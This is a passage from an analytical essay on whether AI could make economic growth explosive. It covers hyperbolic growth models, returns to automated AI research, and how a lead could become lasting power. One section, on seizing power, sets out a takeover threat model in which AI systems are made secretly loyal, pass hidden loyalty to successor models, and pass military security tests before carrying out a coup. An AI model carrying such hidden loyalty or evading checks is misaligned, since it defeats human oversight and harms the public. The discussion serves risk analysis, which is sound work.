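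The predicted date depends even more on what is measured. The model gives a median date of 2175 when fitted to population, but when fitted to income per person it implies that the explosion should have happened by 6600 BCE, because incomes barely changed for thousands of years and then rose abruptly. A formula with one variable can't reproduce both the long stagnation and the recent rise.

Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that becomes important when growth is fast. Inventions take time to spread, people change how they invest when circumstances change, and the economy depends on a limited flow of energy and resources. When he added resources to a version of the model, the boom used them up and output crashed to zero. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it might shoot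 up or collapse. If it shoots up, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause.

His best argument is theoretical and doesn't depend on ancient data. The standard growth model, developed in the 1950s by Robert Solow and others, produces steady growth because economists assume that labour and technology grow at constant rates. If output affects every input, as it surely does over thousands of years, growth in such models is almost never steady, and the economy either speeds up or decays. On this view, acceleration is the normal case, and economists have to explain why growth has been so steady since 1900.

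Davidson's account of researchers and harder ideas is one such explanation, though it has a weakness. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at much the same rate. The number of researchers must have kept rising because a larger share of people went into research, and that share can't rise forever. Davidson accepts that growth may therefore slow this century as population growth does.

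### Hanson's separate growth modes

Roodman treats farming and industry as deviations from one smooth curve. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) treats them as separate eras, each with its own constant growth rate. He found that three such eras, or "modes" (hunting, farming and industry), fit estimates of world output over the past two million years. In each mode, output grew by a factor of a few hundred, at a rate about a hundred times faster than in the mode before.

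In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom quotes Hanson's doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The world economy has never doubled that fast. In Hanson's model, it is still a mixture of farming and industry, and 6.3 years is the doubling time it would reach once industry had taken over completely.

Growth can look hyperbolic while one mode with a constant growth rate replaces another. For example, in an economy where 99 percent of output grows at 0.1 percent a year and the remaining 1 percent grows at 2 percent, total output grows at about 0.12 percent at first. After some 240 years, the fast-growing part makes up half the economy, and total output grows at just over 1 percent. An economist with data only from those years might well fit a hyperbola, because the growth rate rises throughout, even though it would never exceed 2 percent.

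Hanson calculated that if the pattern continued, a new growth mode might appear within a century and double output in a matter of days. He says the evidence suggests this only "weakly", which is fair because he is extrapolating from two transitions. Two years earlier, in the message *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he had expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years. The method can apparently give answers that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

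Over a long enough period, the two accounts are more similar than they look. If the growth rate rises a hundredfold each time output rises a few hundredfold, b is about 0.8, and, as Roodman points out, output would also reach infinity in a finite time over an endless series of such modes. Over the next few decades, the accounts differ in how much warning people would get. On a hyperbola, growth would pass through every rate between today's and the fastest, and with b at 0.55 it would reach 10 percent a year about eighteen years before output became infinite. A new mode could start in a small part of the economy and take over with much less warning.

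### Garfinkel's criticism of the early data

Both accounts rely on estimates of ancient populations. Ben Garfinkel examined the sources of these estimates in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found most of the estimates very unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The better-founded datasets he examined, some of them archaeological, were if anything slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth.

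Garfinkel also ran his own regression on population up to 1700. The confidence interval for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. It includes zero, so growth before industrialization could have been exponential, but it also extends almost to Roodman's 0.55. The data are too poor to establish that growth was hyperbolic or to rule it out.

Garfinkel defined the hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to size, with b equal to 1, because this was Kremer's result. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that this was the wrong thing to test, because any b above zero leads to a singularity. He is right about the mathematics, and his broader definition makes the hypothesis harder to refute, but it doesn't improve the early data.

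The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who disagreed with much of Garfinkel's argument, showed that the evidence for acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. By the usual estimates, population grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same pace, it would have multiplied about 13,000 times over the previous ten thousand years, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have been slower before the year 1 than after it. But suppose the estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500. The same pace over the earlier ten thousand years would then give a hundredfold increase, which is believable, and the acceleration disappears. The database Roodman used to weight his observations gives an uncertainty of 75 percent in either direction for the year 1, so an error of this size is possible.

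Garfinkel prefers the view that growth sped up once, around the Industrial Revolution, rather than continuing an older trend. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals and did almost no organised research, so he finds it plausible that they couldn't grow as fast as industrial ones. Christiano replied that a model with several growth rates has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He added that a long list of differences between the two kinds of society makes a sudden change less likely, unless something caused all those differences to arise together.

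Garfinkel answers that one change may have set off the others. In an account he takes from the economic historian Robert Allen, expanding trade raised wages in England. High wages made it worthwhile to develop labour-saving machines, and cheap coal made it worthwhile to run them. The machines then led to more research. This is a reasonable explanation of how several changes could happen together, though historians have many competing ones.

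The debate was not settled. Garfinkel considers the two accounts about equally plausible, and Christiano summed up the case for another acceleration soon as "maybe, maybe not". Karnofsky's thesis uses the hyperbolic account, but in his Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* he calls the historical data a reasonable but ambiguous fit for it.

### The record since 1960

Recent data are much better, and they don't show acceleration. A commenter on an archived post, *Hyperbolic growth*, points out that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from about 6 percent a year to about 3.5 percent. Three doublings should have raised the growth rate eightfold with b at 1, and should have tripled it even with b at 0.55. The commenter suggests that the growth rate may already have passed its all-time peak.

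Some economists doubt that growth is even exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. In the growth equation, that corresponds to b = −1, so the percentage growth rate falls as productivity rises. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reaches the same conclusion and finds that professional forecasters' predictions also fit this pattern.

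This is not quite evidence against another acceleration. For earlier centuries, Philippon finds that the yearly increase stayed constant for long periods but became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. As in Hanson's and Garfinkel's results, accelerations are rare, and the years between them give little sign of when the next will come.

### What each reading implies for another acceleration

If Roodman's curve still holds, growth should already have accelerated. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson calculates that the model gives a 50 percent chance of 30 percent annual growth by 2043. Growth has been slowing for decades, so it would have to start rising soon and quickly to meet that forecast. Each further decade of steady growth would be more evidence against the curve.

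If Kremer's loop explains the past, growth will not accelerate again by itself. It accelerated because more output produced more inventors, and people no longer have more children when they get richer. Something else would have to turn output into inventors, and Karnofsky and Davidson expect AI to do this. This explanation fits more of the record than Roodman's curve does, because it covers both the long acceleration and the steady growth since 1900. But it is right only if the older acceleration was real, at least in the centuries before 1900.

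Hanson's growth modes imply a jump to a much faster rate of exponential growth, which then stays constant. AI could cause that jump, but the claim that growth accelerates would hold only during the transition. If industrialisation was a one-off, as Garfinkel suspects, history gives no particular reason to expect another speed-up, though it doesn't rule one out.

Most economists don't expect growth to speed up again. In the largest survey of long-run growth forecasts that Davidson could find, the experts' average forecast for growth in world income per person up to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, and all of them thought it 90 percent likely to stay below 5 percent. However, the survey gave them growth rates only for the twentieth century and included no questions about advanced AI. Davidson thinks people who don't trust any of the models should at least not rule out another increase, because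 growth has sped up before and 120 years of steady growth are a small part of the record.

That seems right, but it is far from showing that growth after AI would be hyperbolic. In Kremer's account, b was positive because people used extra output to raise more potential inventors, and the growth rate stopped rising when they stopped doing this. Whether b would become positive again depends on what AI does for research, and we cannot infer that from data on ancient populations.

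## Whether automated research would make growth accelerate

AI that does research could restart Kremer's feedback loop, because anyone with enough computers can run more copies of it. But ideas get harder to find, so a growing number of AI researchers might only keep progress steady. Growth accelerates if the number of researchers rises faster than new ideas become harder to find.

### The research loop

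Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software and that the stock of computers stays fixed. The loop then runs as follows.

1. AI researchers find a way to make AI software more efficient.
2. The same computers can now run more AI researchers.
3. The larger workforce looks for the next improvement.

Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, here the amount of work that AI software gets out of a given set of computers. R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A is R^λ/A^β, so if β is positive and the number of researchers stays constant, growth slows as the technology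 advances.

When AI does the research, R rises with A. In the simplest case the two are proportional, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the workforce. Then

growth rate of A = c·A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. This is the hyperbolic growth equation again, with λ − β in place of b. Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, or in other words if λ/β is above 1. That ratio is the returns to research, in doublings of the technology per doubling of effort.

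With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, doubling A doubles the workforce and makes each further percentage gain take 1.41 times as much work. The workforce grows by more than the difficulty, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last one. With β = 1.25, each percentage gain takes 2.38 times as much work after a doubling. That is more than the doubled workforce can offset, so the next doubling takes 1.19 times as long.

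| β (with λ = 1) | Returns to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |

In the bottom row, AI does all the research and keeps improving itself, yet its progress slows down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue against Good that fully automating AI research is not enough to produce an intelligence explosion. The slow case would still be remarkable, because ten doublings multiply the software's efficiency by about a thousand.

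### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and that steady progress in other fields, including agriculture, has also needed ever more research.

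This shows only that β is above zero, though it is sometimes taken as evidence against an intelligence explosion. To stop automated research from accelerating, β has to be larger than λ. Chips don't meet that condition. Chip density doubled about twenty times while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so the returns to research were roughly 5. For the United States economy as a whole, the same paper's estimates imply returns of only about a third. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, but the loop would accelerate with returns of 5 and slow down with returns of a third.

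The prospect of an intelligence explosion depends on the returns to research in AI software. Cunningham and colleagues estimate these returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which is valid as long as efficiency grows at a steady rate. One estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year, so efficiency triples. Research staff and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. This puts the returns to research at about 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

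The true returns could easily be on either side of the threshold for accelerating growth. Estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. If efficiency rises tenfold while effort triples, the returns are about 2.1. With the same increase in effort, a 2.5-fold rise in efficiency, which is one estimate for training the largest models, gives returns of about 0.8.

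### Measuring the strength of the loop

The simple version of the loop assumes that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. In practice, efficiency has to make AI more capable, and more capable AI has to get more research done. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a term for each of these steps. Progress can accelerate by itself, with no growth in human staff or computing power, if

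(returns to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many tests of AI models. On this index, tripling efficiency adds about seven points. With returns of 1, those seven points would have to triple research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which is about 15 percent more effort per point.

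The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. A gain of 15 percent a point would have raised research effort roughly tenfold between the two models, but Anthropic's staff, in a survey, put their gain from using Claude at about fourfold, or 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not under way.

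Even 9 percent may be too high. People tend to overrate how much a tool helps them, and a fourfold gain on an engineer's own tasks produces a smaller gain in research as a whole, because research also needs experiments. The survey also covered a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the calculation combines one model's usefulness with another's score.

But the threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the higher returns would lower the threshold from 15 percent a point to about 7, and the loop would already be strong enough. The 9 percent average since early 2025 may also understate the gain from the newest models, because the benefit per point seems to be rising. An influential study of experienced programmers at the start of that period found that AI tools made them slower.

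Two of the paper's authors describe its calibration as "very loose" in a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. They see several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Company spending provides another way to estimate the gain per point. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much they contribute. The paper cites figures that imply an extra point on the index is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. A point would therefore add 15 to 30 percent to research effort if running AI took the entire research budget, but only 1.5 to 3 percent if it took a tenth. To reach the 15 percent threshold, AI labour would have to take between half and all of the budget.

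No AI company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. But it is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart in which OpenAI's daily spending on coding agents for the median researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, spending would be $150,000 over 250 working days.

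### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers need computers both to think and to test their ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing to train the final versions of models, and the rest went on experiments and other work that never directly became a product. If every new idea needs a large experiment and a company has a million AI researchers but a fixed number of chips, most of the researchers would be waiting to run their experiments. AI labour would get cheaper, experiments would take up more of the budget, and extra capability would add less and less to research effort.

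This problem is less serious if good thinking can replace experiments. A better researcher might run fewer experiments and choose them more carefully. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, although this helps less if the important experiments have to be run at the scale of the newest models. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure how far researchers and experiments can replace each other, but their results were inconclusive.

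Some improvements to AI software may also be useful only on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is the computing power used to train the model. If T is 10 and A is 5, capability is 50. Doubling A to 10 doubles capability to 100, but raising A further, even to a thousand, adds nothing until T rises too. Research by Hans Gundlach and others suggests that past improvements have been mostly of this kind, with much larger gains for big models than for small ones. If that continued, AI research with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful things to discover.

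AI progress might not always depend on growing computing power. The computing power used in training has grown four- or fivefold a year for many years, so researchers have had little reason to look for improvements other than those that work at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of improvements and find them. Past data can't show whether such improvements exist, because researchers haven't much needed them.

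Data could also be a limit. Some researchers argue that most improvements in AI software come from better training data. AI can help produce some kinds of training data, such as practice problems with answers that a computer can check, but developers can probably benefit only once from filtering out poor text.

### Tasks that resist automation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones considered what happens when machines can do some tasks but not others. If all the tasks are essential, the ones hardest to improve eventually determine how fast the economy grows, however good the machines get at the rest.

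Suppose AI could do nine-tenths of research work instantly, while people still had to do the remaining tenth at their old speed. Research would go ten times faster, and improving AI further at the tasks it already does would add nothing. If AI took over half of the remaining human work each year, the limit would rise to twenty times the old speed, then forty, then eighty. This exponential growth would be very fast, but the growth rate would stay constant rather than accelerate. The limit would disappear only when people had nothing essential left to do. The last few tasks therefore matter far more than the time people now spend on them would suggest.

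Anthropic has already encountered a mild form of this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, as Claude produced more code, the company found that the speed of human review limited its progress. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. Letting AI do the reviewing too would remove the constraint, but it would also remove the human check. A company that wants to keep people in charge of its research therefore has to accept some limit on its speed.

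Partial automation can still produce a burst of rapid progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model development than with others, and they call the result a "growth spurt". If training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. Some steps also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A growth spurt would be hard to distinguish from the start of an intelligence explosion until the easy gains ran out.

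### What AI companies have measured

AI companies can best see how much research AI does. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that people wrote the code for the first Claude by hand. From 2023 they used chatbots for short pieces of code, and from 2025 they had agents that could write and edit whole files.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of AI's role in the company's AI research and development. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to 5, where AI works entirely alone. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude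 led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90 percent of the work and worked fully alone in none of it. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share Claude led at 1 percent in March, so nearly all of the rise happened in about five months.

Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so an AI system was grading its own contribution. Anthropic says it will let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these, which would make the figures easier to trust.

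Even an accurate index would not measure the speed of research. If the 26 percent were a share of working time, and Claude did all of that work instantly while nothing else changed, research would go about a third faster. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to supervise the work it leads.

Anthropic's safety assessments suggest the effect has been modest so far. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers, and that it did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. This is broadly consistent with the index, since a model can lead a quarter of the tasks in a research programme without being able to replace the people who decide what the programme should be.

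The newest models usually beat human experts who get 8 to 40 hours to work on well-defined optimisation problems, but they still fail most of the hardest debugging tasks. Models are also getting better at choosing what to do next. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, models released in 2025 did better about half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

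Forecasts about automated research often treat autonomy and acceleration as the same thing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help will exist by the end of 2028. If the returns to research were 0.8, such a system could exist and progress would still slow down. In August 2025, METR asked about acceleration directly in a small study of whether the growth rate of "effective compute", which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting, gave it 8 percent. Both groups answered before the sharp rise in AI-led research in 2026, so the same people might well give higher figures now.

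### From faster AI progress to faster economic growth

AI research could accelerate without the rest of the economy doing so. The loop requires only the abilities that improve AI software, which AI learns relatively easily because a computer can check whether a program runs faster. Cunningham and colleagues call these abilities "narrow" and the ones that most paid work requires "broad". If broad abilities depend on data that is slow to collect, such as records of how experienced people handle unusual cases, software could improve at a rising rate while economic output hardly changed. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term. They add that a narrow system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly make it broad.

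AI has had little visible effect on the wider economy so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine out of ten reported that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three. Executives may be poor judges of a technology changing this fast, but if explosive growth were close, AI would presumably be having a larger effect by now.

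In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus tried to specify what an approaching explosion in economic growth would look like. His central question was whether computers and software can replace other inputs or only make them more useful. If they can replace them, signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising capital share should appear in economic statistics well before any explosion. Nordhaus tested for such signs and concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the AI systems that now do research, so his result provides little evidence about their effects. His tests are still useful because they rely on economic data rather than opinions about AI.

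Trammell and Korinek (2023) review economic models of automated research and automated production in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They find that automating research alone might or might not accelerate growth, depending largely on how well many researchers can work in parallel, whereas automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically under almost any standard assumptions.

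Today machines and workers need each other, so whichever is scarcer limits output. If machines could do all the work, output would be

Y = A·K + B·L

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and B is how productive they are. A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. People could add machines without having to find workers for them. With A fixed at 1, the number of machines would double every year. If technology also improved, they might double in the first year and triple in the second.

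Land and other natural resources would slow this down. People can't produce more land, and it earns less than 5 percent of income. With a land share of 5 percent, full automation would raise the capital share from about 33 percent to 95 percent. In Trammell and Korinek's model, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by one minus the capital share. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, output would grow by about 1.5 percent a year now and about 20 percent a year after automation. That would be unlike anything in history, but growth would still be exponential as long as technology kept improving at the same rate.

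If machines did all the research as well, even low returns to research could make growth accelerate. In the same model, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 20 percent, because people use the extra output to build more machines. If research effort also rises by 20 percent, and the returns are only a third, as estimated for the whole American economy, technology improves by a further 6 or 7 percent, several times the original improvement. The loop would stop accelerating only if the returns fell below 5 percent. The condition that λ/β must be above 1 therefore applies only when the stock of computers and other machines is fixed. It determines whether AI software could improve explosively within a few months or years, before anyone had time to build many more machines.

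Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek analyze in general terms how such feedback loops combine in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They set out a matrix of how strongly each input that can accumulate, such as software, chips or data, speeds up the growth of every other input. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops, and growth accelerates if it is above 1. Several loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can therefore do so together.

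Cunningham and colleagues simplify this condition for AI into a sum of the strengths of the software loop and of the economic loops, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. They estimate the strength of the software loop at a little under 0.6, so the economic loops would have to supply a little over 0.4 to bring the total to 1. Nobody has measured the economic loops well. They already operate inside AI companies, whose revenue has been roughly tripling each year. These companies also raise large sums from investors who expect revenue to keep growing.

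Economic loops run more slowly than software loops because they require building chip factories, power stations and data centres. This construction also meets political resistance. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Spending on AI can't grow much faster than the economy forever, so unless economic growth speeds up, money for more chips will eventually run short.

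Whether the whole economy accelerates therefore depends less on the returns to research than on whether machines can do physical work, including building more machines. Trammell and Korinek expect that machines will one day do such work, even if AI improves slowly. As long as these machines can be built at some price and wages keep rising, they will eventually become cheaper than workers.

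## How faster growth could turn a lead into lasting control

Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, but one is a year behind the other. The leader is always ahead by as much as it grew over the past year. If both grow at a constant 2 percent, the gap stays at 2 percent. If the growth rate rises, the gap widens, even though the follower is still only a year behind.

### What a one-year lead is worth

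On a hyperbolic path with b equal to 1, output is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite in the model. If the leader has r years left, a follower one year behind has r + 1, so

leader's output / follower's output = (r + 1)/r = 1 + 1/r

With 50 years left, the leader is 2 percent ahead. With one year left it is twice as large as the follower, and with a tenth of a year left it is 11 times as large. At that last point the follower's economy is still growing at about 90 percent a year, but the leader's is growing at 1,000 percent. With b at 0.55, Roodman's estimate for world history, the leader is about 3.5 times as large with a year left and almost 80 times as large with a tenth of a year left.

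Two countries can diverge even if they have the same output today. Suppose one is growing at 2 percent a year and the other at 1.98 percent. If those rates stayed constant, the faster country's output would be 1 percent larger after fifty years. If both countries instead followed hyperbolic paths with b equal to 1, the slower country's output would reach infinity about six months after the faster country's. A tenth of a year before the faster country reached that point, its output would be six times as large as the slower country's.

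But the follower always reaches the leader's present level a year later. If growth stops at some physical limit, the follower reaches that limit a year after the leader and the gap disappears. If growth settles at a constant rate, the leader stays ahead by one year's growth. For example, if output doubled every year, the leader would stay twice as large as the follower. An 11-fold advantage might last only weeks, and to gain lasting control the leader would have to use it in that time, for example to stop the follower's growth or seize resources the follower needs.

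The calculation also assumes that each country grows by its own efforts, but in Kremer's account of history, growth depended on people copying one another's ideas. If the follower needs at most a month to copy anything the leader invents, it is never more than a month behind.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country can have a larger economy than its rival without controlling it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adapts a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, in which an actor has power if it can "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". A country with 11 times its rival's output could probably do this without fighting, by outspending the rival on weapons, buying up scarce materials and offering other countries better terms for their loyalty.

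A company would find this much harder because it starts much smaller. A company that produced 1 percent of world output, more than any company does now, would have to grow 99-fold to match the rest of the world, even if no one else grew. It would also need to buy chips, electricity and land from people who could raise their prices or refuse to sell.

A company might take a large lead in AI labour well before it had a large share of the economy. Forethought estimates that the number of AI researchers the world could run, at a given level of ability, is growing about 25-fold a year. Running them more efficiently accounts for a factor of about ten, and additional chips for a factor of 2.5. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a company four months ahead could run about 2.2 times as many AI researchers as a rival with the same number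 of chips. This advantage is useful, but a rival with 2.2 times as many chips would cancel it. The lead would become overwhelming only if improvement sped up a great deal, or if the leader also had most of the chips.

When one country outgrows the others, its citizens might share the benefits and the power. *The value of moral diversity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if one country dominated the world, political power might belong either to its citizens or to its rulers. So national dominance puts a few people in charge only if they also control the country.

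### Weapons and hacking

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, compares AI to the cars that police need to catch criminals in cars. Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* that AI can now find so many flaws in important software that developers have to use AI to find and fix them in time. She expects defenders to need AI against financial fraud, propaganda and drones too. Eventually every country's armed forces would depend on AI for protection against everyone else's. A large lead in AI would then bring an advantage in all these fields at once. Cotra thinks this would be dangerous even if the AI did what its operators wanted, particularly during an intelligence explosion.

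Hacking would probably give the leader an advantage before other weapons did. Forethought expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. An AI company could improve its hacking systems inside its own data centres, but it would need factories and test ranges to produce a fleet of drones. A cyberattack could also help the leader just by delaying its rival. If the leader had a tenth of a year left on the hyperbolic path, an attack that put its follower two years behind instead of one would make the leader 21 times as large as the follower instead of 11 times.

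The effects so far are commercial. *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* describes Anthropic delaying the wide release of its Mythos model because it was too good at hacking. If attackers have the best model, defenders must buy one at least as good, so both sides pay the companies with the best models. This could make those companies very rich, but selling protection to banks doesn't give a company control over anyone. To gain control through hacking, it would have to attack or threaten a state that could cut off its electricity and arrest its staff. Its victims would also repair the flaws it had used.

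The closest historical precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. The economist Kaushik Basu notes that this was the only period in which anyone used atomic bombs in war. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, he argues that restraint took hold only once the Soviet Union and other countries also had the bomb, and that the same may be true of AI. The monopoly also shows that a country can be the only one with a decisive weapon for four years without gaining lasting control over its main rival.

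One reassuring case doesn't prove much, though. The United States had few bombs at first and did not try to use its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme by force, but another leader might. Rivals would also have less time to respond, because technology would advance faster while governments still deliberated at their old pace. Forethought imagines the past century's technology arriving ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the American monopoly would have lasted about five months. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum during the Cuban missile crisis.

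### Seizing power without soldiers or officials

A would-be dictator has always needed many people to obey. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, officials can delay them, and taxpayers can stop paying. The head of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, writing in a personal capacity, traces this idea to the philosopher David Hume, who observed that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. Dean argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that AI could end this dependence on other people, because a state could project force with machines, automate its bureaucracy and raise its revenue from data centres.

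*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could exploit this. A head of state might insist that military robots obey him even when his orders break the law. Rivalry with other countries could push an army to adopt such robots before anyone had built adequate safeguards. Once robots had replaced enough soldiers, a coup would no longer need human supporters.

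The head of an AI company doesn't command an army, so he would need a less direct method. Davidson and colleagues suggest that he could first replace the company's staff with AI systems loyal to him, then instruct those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal as well. That generation would pass the hidden loyalty on to the successors it designed. If the army later bought robots built on these systems, the robots could pass its security tests and, once deployed, carry out a coup. A few compromised systems might be enough, since a developer can make any number of copies of one model.

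A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use its advantage in strategic planning, persuasion and hacking to gain influence gradually until it could take over. This route depends on a lead more than the others do. The loyal-robot route does not need one, because a president could still carry out a coup at home even if every other army used the same AI.

Replacing generals and officials with AI would be difficult because they decide what an army or a ministry buys, and they have every reason to resist. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* describes a Chinese monitoring system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The article also points out that AI systems need engineers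 and data scientists to run them, so a ruler who dismissed his officials would still depend on a small technical staff.

That second point applies more to today's systems than to advanced AI, which by definition could do the engineers' work. Officials' resistance is more durable because it comes earlier, while people still hold the jobs. But it may be fading in some places. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years, and a Russian minister has said that AI could replace half of his country's officials.

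AI also helps people who resist authoritarian leaders. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), it gives those leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but it gives activists the means to organise and makes corruption much harder to hide. These effects constrain a regime that worries about public anger. They would constrain a regime much less if its army and workforce were machines, because exposing a ruler's crimes matters only if people can then refuse to serve him.

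### Losing the power to bargain

Ordinary people could lose their influence without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies have served human interests largely because they needed human workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI becomes more competitive in these roles, that reason weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less to lose if its citizens are unhappy.

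Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to spread from one part of society to another. For example, people might vote to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on changing the law and public opinion. That would let them replace more workers and earn more. Leaders who resisted would lose to those who went along. The researchers think the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

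Rose Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes a political version of this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, elections continue, and the candidate who offers voters the most generous benefits wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people read and believe.

Full automation could remove the economic basis of workers' bargaining power. In Trammell and Korinek's model, nearly all income would then go to the owners of machines and land, and workers would have very little to withhold in a strike. It is much less clear whether they would also lose their political power, because there has never been a democracy in which almost no one's work was needed. Pensioners don't work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments take care not to offend them. But pensioners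 live in societies where working people run the police, the courts and the tax offices, and those people would probably refuse to help abolish elections.

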